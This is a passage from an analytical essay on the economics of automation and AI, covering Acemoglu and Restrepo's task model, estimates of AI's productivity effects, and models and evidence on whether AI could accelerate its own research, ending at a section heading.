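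Even if the balance between automation and new tasks is stable, labour's share may not return to its former level. It does return if automation pulled ahead because several inventions happened to arrive together. But if automation has become permanently easier to invent than new tasks, the economy settles on a new path with a lower labour share and perhaps fewer people in work. In their brief for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo considered the second explanation more plausible for recent decades.

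### Where automation reinforces itself

Capital accumulation is the most clearly reinforcing part of the model. Machines produce output, people save some of the income, and the savings buy more machines. If people save a constant share of income, the strength of this loop equals the machines' share of income. With 30 automated tasks, the strength is 0.3, meaning that a 1 per cent increase in machines raises output, and therefore investment, by 0.3 per cent. Automating ten more tasks raises the strength to 0.4.

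If machines do not wear out and nothing else changes, their number K grows according to dK/dt = sK^0.4, where s is a constant that depends on the savings rate. This has the same form as the equation for technology in the three regimes of growth, with φ = 0.4, so percentage growth slows. If machines did all 100 tasks, φ would be one, and steady exponential growth could continue without any human labour. Growth may speed up before then, because each newly automated task raises φ. For growth to keep accelerating on its own after that, the machines would also have to keep improving as a result of growth, for example because they do research.

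Deepening adds to the loop because better machines raise output, which pays for more investment. Jones and Tonetti measured automation's contribution to US growth over the past 70 years and conclude that its main benefit was to replace slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines on a growing number of tasks. In their simulation, growth accelerates slowly for decades, and output in 2040 is only about 4 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. The tasks that people still do become a bottleneck because buyers in the model cannot easily replace one task with another. Making the automated tasks almost free therefore helps little when the rest remain slow. The example with 100 tasks understates this problem because it assumes constant spending shares.

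Research directed at automation can also reinforce it. When machines get cheaper, automation becomes more profitable, so firms pay for more research on it, and the results allow more automation. For this to become a self-reinforcing loop, the research would also have to make the next round of automation cheaper or easier. AI might do that, since a company that has automated its invoices has the data and software to try automating its contracts. But Acemoglu and Restrepo treat changes in how easy automation is to invent as coming from outside the model, and they did not measure whether past automation causes them.

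### Why there may be too much automation

Firms can automate too much even when automation is self-correcting. Suppose a union agreement sets a factory worker's pay at $30 an hour, the worker's next best job would pay $20, and a machine can do the work for $25. Automating saves the factory $5 an hour, but society uses $25 worth of resources to free labour worth $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the extra $10 in the worker's pay a rent, and show that rents lead to more automation and fewer new tasks than a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would choose.

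Taxes can also encourage automation. In 2020, Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and recent investment in equipment and software at roughly 5 to 10 per cent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* estimates that the loss of rents has offset 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation in the United States since 1980.

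The argument about excessive automation concerns the level of automation, although it is sometimes described as a runaway process. A tax advantage can cause a one-time increase to too high a level without making automation grow from year to year. Excessive automation may even weaken capital accumulation, because machines that barely raise output generate little extra income to invest.

### Displacement and new tasks in the United States, 1947–2017

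If automation reliably corrected itself, faster displacement should sooner or later bring more new tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both for the US economy. The figures show how much each effect changed the demand for labour per year:

| Effect on labour demand | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement through new tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
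| Net | −0.01% | −0.35% |

For the first forty years, the two effects almost cancelled out. Then displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed, which reduced labour demand by about 10 per cent over thirty years. Productivity growth also slowed, from about 2.4 to 1.5 per cent a year, so it offset less of the loss.

The second period is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the balancing result. Thirty years should be long enough for cheaper labour to encourage at least some new tasks, yet the measured effect was in the opposite direction. The correction may be very slow, or automation may have become easier to invent than new tasks. The model allows for both, so it is difficult to refute with these data.

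Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the two effects from changes in labour's share of income within industries, adjusted for changes in wages and the cost of capital, without observing the tasks themselves. They counted a decline over about five years as displacement and an increase as reinstatement. If an industry automated some tasks and created others in the same five years, this method captures only the difference, so both effects could be larger than estimated. Rising profit margins can also be mistaken for displacement.

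### How much AI adds to productivity

Acemoglu has used the task model to estimate the effects of AI, and his estimates are far below most forecasts. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements. Under this rule, the gain for the whole economy equals the share of it that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving in that share.

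Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the US economy. Firms could profitably automate about 23 per cent of that work within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of the total. Two experiments, one on customer service and one on writing tasks, suggested average savings of 27 per cent in labour costs, or about 14 per cent of total costs. Savings of 14 per cent on 4.6 per cent of the economy come to roughly two thirds of 1 per cent over the decade. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate because later tasks would be harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments. In June 2026 he still expected total factor productivity to rise by about 0.55 per cent over ten years, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

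GDP would rise by more than productivity, because firms would also invest in new equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP increase as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years.

Critics have mostly objected to what the calculation leaves out. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution post on an early version of the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Acemoglu excludes gains from better science because they may take more than ten years to arrive. He argues that if large gains came in years 10 to 15, the paper would be misleading even if it were literally correct. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* lists four ways AI could raise productivity in Acemoglu's framework. His headline figure covers two, the automation of further tasks and help for workers in the tasks they keep. It leaves out deepening (higher productivity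 in tasks already automated) and new tasks, although Acemoglu and Restrepo credit new tasks with sustaining the demand for labour in the past.

Different inputs change the result as much as different channels do. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares two applications of the same framework, puts Acemoglu's estimate at about 0.06 percentage points of productivity growth a year and Anthropic's at 0.7 to 1.8 points, which is 12 to 30 times as large. Anthropic used real conversations with Claude, which cover far more kinds of work than the two experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate. But it had Claude estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI, and people may use a chatbot mainly where it helps most. Part of the gap also exists because Anthropic measured output per hour, which includes the effect of extra investment.

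The critics have the better case here. Acemoglu's estimate of cost savings is based on tools available in 2023 or earlier, and AI agents now complete software projects that those tools could not have attempted. If AI affected a quarter of the economy and saved 40 per cent of costs there, his formula would give a gain of 10 per cent over a decade, or about one percentage point a year. That would be large by historical standards, but far below the forecast of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, contrasts Acemoglu's 0.5 per cent over a decade with Amodei's 10 to 20 per cent a year. At Amodei's rates, the economy would grow to between 2.6 and 6.2 times its size in ten years.

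National statistics cannot yet resolve the disagreement between Acemoglu and Anthropic. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of the evidence up to March 2026, Imas sees the first signs of AI in the aggregate figures after a large upward revision. But an effect of 0.06 points a year would be undetectable in data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised by 0.3 points between November and December 2026. Even an effect of one point a year would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes over a short period.

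None of these applications of Hulten's theorem contains a feedback loop. They estimate a one-off gain from a given set of AI abilities, so the size of the estimate can't establish whether acceleration will happen.

### Whether AI creates new tasks

In the MIT article, Acemoglu asks, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" and says that nobody knows yet. The model assumes that people have a comparative advantage in new tasks. Railways needed repairs, which created work for mechanics. An AI system that writes software creates work for people who check the code, and at Anthropic human review became a bottleneck. But another AI system may learn to do the checking.

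AI has already created some new tasks for people. In January 2026, LinkedIn estimated that AI had created 1.3 million jobs worldwide, including AI engineers, data annotators and engineers who adapt AI systems for customers. It counted another 600,000 jobs in data centres. Together, these jobs make up less than 0.1 per cent of the world's workforce. The figures also cover only added jobs, so comparing reinstatement with displacement would require knowing how many tasks AI has taken over in the same period, including within jobs that still exist.

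In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, David Autor and colleagues find that new kinds of work pay a premium and go disproportionately to young and well-educated people. This is a further reason for caution, because AI would affect the same people early if it took over entry-level office tasks. The data end in 2023, which is too early to tell whether the pattern will continue with generative AI.

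Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson argued in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies will invest too little in AI that creates new tasks unless policy encourages it. For instance, an electrician with an AI assistant might diagnose faults that used to require a specialist. Like the 2018 model, their proposal assumes that the direction of research can change, but it departs from the more optimistic reading of that model, in which cheaper labour would be enough to create the new tasks.

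### Labour's share of US income in 2026

The latest figures for labour income look like a sign of strong displacement. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output. The *International Business Times* reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share was below half.

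In the example economy, labour's share could fall from 60 to 50 per cent because machines had taken over ten more tasks, or because firms with market power had begun charging 20 per cent above their costs. In the second case, labour would receive 60 of every 120 dollars of income, even though no more tasks had been automated. AI could contribute to such profits without replacing any workers, for example if chip makers earned unusually high margins during a building boom.

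Labour's measured share of income also depends on how statisticians calculate it. Employee pay excludes the earnings of the self-employed, so the figure falls when a designer leaves a company and does the same work as a freelancer. Gross income includes the money that firms need to replace old equipment. Computer chips become obsolete much faster than buildings, so a shift of investment towards data centres lowers labour's share of gross income even if its share of income after replacement costs stays the same.

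A stable labour share also doesn't prove that little is happening. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement between 1947 and 1987 was two thirds as fast as in the following thirty years, but new tasks offset almost all of its effect on labour's share. To identify AI's effect, researchers would have to compare industries that adopted it early with similar ones that did not, and track their wages, profit margins and new kinds of work as well as labour's share. Displacement had already outpaced new tasks for three decades before ChatGPT appeared, so robots and older software may have caused more of the automation-driven part of the decline than AI did.

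## How AI can speed up the research that improves AI

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows for acceleration only if machines keep improving because they take part in research. AI research is the most direct case, since an AI system can help build its successor. Whether this loop can accelerate on its own depends on how much a better system speeds up research and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

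### From human researchers to automated ones

Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, in the form that includes researchers, reads

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and L is the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, based on the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

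If the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent, progress speeds up by λ per cent. Economists usually assume that λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, the direct effect of past progress on new progress is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, well below the threshold of one.

Cunningham and colleagues add AI capabilities as another research input. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency, multiplied by the elasticity of research progress with respect to capabilities. (The scale for capabilities doesn't matter, because a scale that doubles the first elasticity halves the second.) With human researchers and compute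 constant, progress accelerates if

direct effect + strength of the loop through capabilities > 1

The table applies this condition to a direct effect of 0.4 and three possible loops. The first doubling of efficiency always takes one year.

| Loop through capabilities | Sum | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 52% longer | 42 years |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 1.9 years |
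| 0.7 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 6.4 months |

A loop of 0.5 shortens the tenth doubling from 42 years to less than two, even though it doesn't meet the condition. With a loop of 0.7, which does, the first three doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months, and noisy data could easily hide that change. It would therefore be hard to tell in the first few years which side of the threshold AI research was on.

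The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the research. In the recent models Ord describes, a fixed stock of chips can run more automated researchers as algorithms improve, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency allows 1 per cent more researchers, who speed up progress by λ per cent. This assumes that algorithms that reduce the compute needed to train AI also reduce the compute needed to run it. The loop then has strength λ, and the condition 1 − β + λ > 1 reduces to λ > β.

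Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. If research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*). The loop of 0.5 in the table corresponds to an r of 0.83 and the loop of 0.7 to an r of 1.17.

Ord points out that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, since the automated researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards these models as a rough lower bound, because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent.

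### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that if only the total amount of labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and uses a task model instead of simply counting researchers.

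The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed that model for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). It resembles Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, and assumes that doing more of one task can't fully make up for neglecting another. Tadepalli applies it to AI research, where AI can do some tasks and only people can do others. AI can then improve in efficiency, by doing more work per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do, or in what Tadepalli calls capability, by becoming able to do a larger share of the tasks.

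Making AI more efficient at the tasks it can already do speeds up research only to a limit. Suppose AI can do half of a laboratory's tasks, and every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. Even if AI labour became free, moving all the researchers to the other half of the work would only double the laboratory's output. If extra work on one task can partly replace work on another, as in Tadepalli's main calculation, the ceiling is about six times the original output. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that do not get cheaper come to dominate the total cost.

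Automating a wider range of tasks is not enough either. If the laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its chips can run AI labour equivalent to 1,000 more, its total capacity cannot exceed that of 2,000 researchers, even if AI learns to do 99 per cent of the tasks, because the same compute is spread over more tasks.

Progress in this model therefore depends on the slower of the two improvements. Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised full automation as the route to explosive growth. Tadepalli shows that growth can still be explosive if a few human tasks remain at every stage, provided their share shrinks fast enough.

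To check whether recent progress meets both conditions, Tadepalli compares each improvement with the growth of research input, which he approximates by staff numbers at leading AI companies. Staff numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold, so efficiency has doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research input.

For the share of tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50 per cent probability. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. Returns above one meet the condition:

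| Condition | Estimated returns | 95% interval | Simulations that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only combine ranges of rough published estimates. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

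The capability estimate is probably too favourable. It relies on 96 software and research tasks with known completion times and clear criteria for success, while much of a senior researcher's work is deciding what is worth trying. The calculation also omits experimental compute, AI with better research judgement than any human, and the case where AI does everything.

### Human judgement

Researchers often call the ability to choose promising directions "taste". If AI can write code and run experiments but lacks taste, human judgement becomes the bottleneck in Tadepalli's model.

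The evidence on how well AI can do AI research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared AI and human decisions about research. In April 2026, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days.

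A METR experiment from July 2026 suggests that extra spending on AI agents does not yet make up for such weaknesses. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent speed-up. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

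Cunningham and colleagues compare this with picking apples, where an agent quickly takes everything within reach and then gains little from searching longer. The METR result comes from a single run, and a more capable model may find improvements that this one could not. The result does show that running more copies of a model is a poor substitute for using a better one, which supports Tadepalli's distinction.

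### Experimental compute

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If AI multiplies the number of ideas while the number of chips stays the same, most of the new ideas may have to wait to be tested.

How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above one, enough thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. If it is below one, the experiments eventually set a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what this means for acceleration after AI has become able to do all of a researcher's thinking. Here are their conditions with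 a direct effect of 0.4 and λ of 0.7, on the assumption that compute and labour matter equally when σ is one:

| Elasticity of substitution | Long-run sum | Does progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 | Yes |
| Exactly 1 | 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75 | No |
| Below 1 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | No |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from the size of this response. At that value, labour would easily replace compute.

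They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers as models grew, and the estimate of σ fell to about zero. If that estimate is right, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There were only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. That assumption alone made the number of large experiments constant. You's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that its research compute was nine times its training compute, not one third of it, although he may define the two categories differently. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The first estimate also fell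 from 2.58 to 0.89 in one check with different compute prices, crossing the dividing line.

The usual reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests.

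More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same factor. If companies use the savings to build more capable models, experiments scaled to match those models will need as many chips as before.

The cleanest test would be to randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, but that is expensive. As a cheap first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

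### Data

AI systems also need training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of online text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that surpass them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress has come from better data.

If Millidge is right, the loop could weaken, because filtering out bad training text produces a largely one-time gain. But a comparison of older web datasets found that most were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, which is small compared with the total progress of the past decade. Anson Ho and colleagues have also argued that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data.

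AI research may be less limited by a shortage of data than other fields. A model can produce its own training data by writing many versions of a program, running them and learning from those that work. AI could also design exercises for training later models. In biology, a model may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result, which may then be unclear. A lack of data is therefore more likely to keep AI's progress uneven across fields than to stop AI from improving its own code.

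### Training compute

The limit on training compute is easier to overlook, because some algorithms are useful only at large scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out why, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Together, the innovations improved efficiency less than tenfold in these experiments.

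Much of the missing progress seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In one comparison of small models, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers, and 29 times as much at a higher level of performance. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an early form of the transformer an advantage of about 350-fold.

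Another scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured in doublings. Innovations that help equally at every scale improved efficiency by a factor of only 2.6 in eleven years. If Tadepalli had used only that figure for efficiency, the estimated returns would have been about 0.1 instead of 1.07.

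In the past, growing compute kept increasing the value of algorithms that researchers had already found. If the feedback loop between AI and AI research had to run on a fixed number of chips, the measured rate of algorithmic progress could drop sharply even if researchers kept working at the same pace. Researchers could also overlook good ideas, since a transformer tested only at a small scale looks like a modest improvement.

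Researchers may have found algorithms for large-scale training because they expected compute to grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with a fixed number of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of them. Economists call this directed technical change. The explanation is plausible, but it is still a conjecture about what researchers would find if they looked elsewhere.

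Gundlach and colleagues' numbers are also uncertain. The largest transformer in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 350-fold advantage is a long extrapolation. They didn't study innovations after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. They detected the transformer's growing advantage in small models, which suggests that small experiments can sometimes reveal what will work at scale, at least for researchers who already know what to test.

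### Growth spurts

Even if AI overcomes some of these bottlenecks, it will probably help with certain parts of model training more than others. Cunningham and colleagues represent this with two parts whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is total efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. If both start at 1 and AI improves only the second part, the following happens:

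| A₂ | Total efficiency A | Gain since the start | Second part's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33-fold | 33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82-fold | 9% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98-fold | 1% |

Total efficiency can at most double, as in the earlier example of a training program with two equal steps. The last column is also the elasticity of total efficiency with respect to the second part's efficiency, so the feedback loop weakens as that part becomes more efficient.

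A larger starting share allows a larger gain, but acceleration can still end early. Suppose the second part uses 99 per cent of the compute at first, its direct effect is 0.4, and the loop through capabilities would have a strength of 0.7 if AI could improve everything. Total efficiency could eventually rise 100-fold, but under Cunningham and colleagues' condition for this case, growth accelerates only while the second part uses more than 94 per cent of the compute. Its share falls to that level once efficiency has risen about sixfold, and the growth rate falls from then on.

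Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where people or programs can easily check the results, such as in making finished models run faster. New model designs are harder to judge. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. After a spurt of progress fades, a new generation of AI could start another by learning to improve the part that held back the last one.

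### The case for an explosion

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI able to automate AI research could set off a runaway loop even without more chips. Their main evidence is how quickly research effort has improved algorithms in the past. From this they estimate that r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is between 1 and 4. They also take seriously the months needed to train a model from scratch and the compute needed for experiments, but find possible ways around both obstacles. For instance, developers can improve an existing model instead of starting again, and more efficient training can shorten later runs.

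In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, developed the argument further. They expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work AI automates, because it is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to automate it and plenty of data on how their own staff work.

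AI could greatly expand the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run 20 million automated researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The comparison assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems.

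The figures for the returns to research, r, come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If such returns persisted after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 17 months.

That calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by more than 2.6. Economists normally expect less than a doubling, and a meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns from adding research effort. With λ at one and r unchanged, reaching the tenfold speed would take about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion therefore depends much more on r being above one than on λ being high.

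Chan and colleagues accept Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that AI is still below the threshold but getting closer, and they think the stakes are high enough to justify preparing now.

### The case against an explosion

The most serious objection is that the estimates of r come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so they may credit researchers with progress that needed more chips. If a third of the measured progress depended on growing compute, an r of 1.4 would fall to 0.93 once compute stopped growing, and the loop would fade. Gundlach and colleagues' results make a correction of at least this size plausible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the bias but also list omissions that could make the estimates too low, such as improvements made after a model's initial training.

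The historical data are also poor. A researcher studying chess programs, for example, might count either just the people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field these numbers grow at very different rates. Erdil and colleagues found that many measures of research effort explain the data no better than assuming that effort has no effect. Their central estimate of r for the chess program Stockfish was 0.83, below the threshold of one. In two of the three areas of AI research that Ho and Whitfill studied, the 90 per cent interval for r extends below one.

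Full automation would also take the model far beyond the conditions economists have tested, from fields that grew by a few per cent a year to an explosion that adds millions of researchers almost at once. Some problems can't be solved until earlier ones have been, however many researchers there are. Training runs that last three months or more create a similar delay. In Ord's model, a minimum time between generations of AI is enough to keep growth from reaching infinity in finite time.

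Sceptics can also point to the METR experiment, in which agents made quick gains and then levelled off. If the same happens across AI research, companies will get a burst of easy improvements from each new model, then wait for the next one. Extra AI labour may do little to shorten that wait, because its length would depend on experiments, training time and the supply of chips.

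## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

Estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI research range from no significant effect to more than tenfold, largely because they measure different things. AI can write most of a company's code without saving its staff much time, and the time it does save may be on work that adds little to their research. Even researchers who get far more done may have to wait for chips to test their ideas. A gain can therefore shrink at every step between writing code and building a better model.

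### Code written

The biggest numbers are for code. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and code per contributor has risen eightfold. Anthropic says its staff first copied short snippets from chatbots into their editors, then let agents edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Most of the increase came in 2026. According to METR researcher Kwa (2026), code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

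Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, partly because AI tends to write more of them for the same result. In a 2025 METR comparison, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI as without it. Adjusting for this with Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 reduces an eightfold increase in code to a 4.4-fold one. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write before. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used it to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

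Anthropic's estimate of its overall speedup from AI was much lower than the code figures. In the April 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company judged that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. It said AI was helping mainly with engineering and less with research judgement.

### Time saved

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure time saved. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. They took about 20 per cent longer with AI, but Kwa recalls that they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

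METR repeated the trial with newer tools later that year. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For newly recruited developers, the estimated saving was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

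Both figures are probably too low. Developers who gained most from AI had reason to avoid a trial that might make them work without it, or to withhold the tasks where they needed it most. METR concluded that AI had probably sped developers up by the end of 2025, but that this selection hid the size of the effect. As tools improve, such trials also become harder to run, because doing the same tasks without AI adds more and more work.

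### The value of the work

Time saved on a task matters little if the task was hardly worth doing. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two working days. That is a sixteenfold gain in speed, but if the dashboard makes little difference to the project, the gain in value is close to zero.

METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

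Even those answers may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

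The trend in these estimates is somewhat more informative than their level. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerate by a similar factor for each year, the increase from 2025 to 2026 is real, although respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory.

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's internal chat, the median answer was a fourfold increase in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI systems if its technical employees could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls it very unlikely that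 AI was already that useful.

A likely explanation is that the employees were thinking of speed. METR suspects that people in such polls estimate how long their present tasks would take without AI, including the many they took on only because those tasks took little effort with AI. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

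### From code to research output

The code figures are more useful if one asks what they imply about research. Kwa does this with a simple model, whose assumptions some colleagues at METR dispute. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and a 1 per cent increase in code raises their research output by 0.5 per cent, eight times as much code gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research output per person

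Surprisingly, the answer hardly changes even if code is of little use without more thinking to go with it. The table shows Kwa's results for different elasticities of substitution between coding and other work, where a low value means that one cannot easily replace the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
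| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

If extra code were of little use by itself, researchers would have shifted time from coding to thinking and planning, and they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding vastly more productive. If code could easily replace other work, they would now be coding most of the day, so a much smaller speed-up per hour would explain the same output.

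The result is more sensitive to assumptions about the code itself. Kwa's estimate falls to about twofold with the correction for wordy code and the assumption that AI helps less with the most important programs. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code because it has become more fun. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5-fold, counting only the effect of coding agents.

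More productive researchers still share a limited supply of chips, so research speeds up less than their productivity does. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a 1 per cent increase in labour speeds up research by 0.55 per cent and a 1 per cent increase in compute by 0.45 per cent. By this rule, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity per researcher makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a gain of about 3.5-fold. Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that its progress had not doubled, though its phrase "well short of" looks rather cautious beside an estimated 1.8-fold speed-up.

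### The pace of progress at Anthropic

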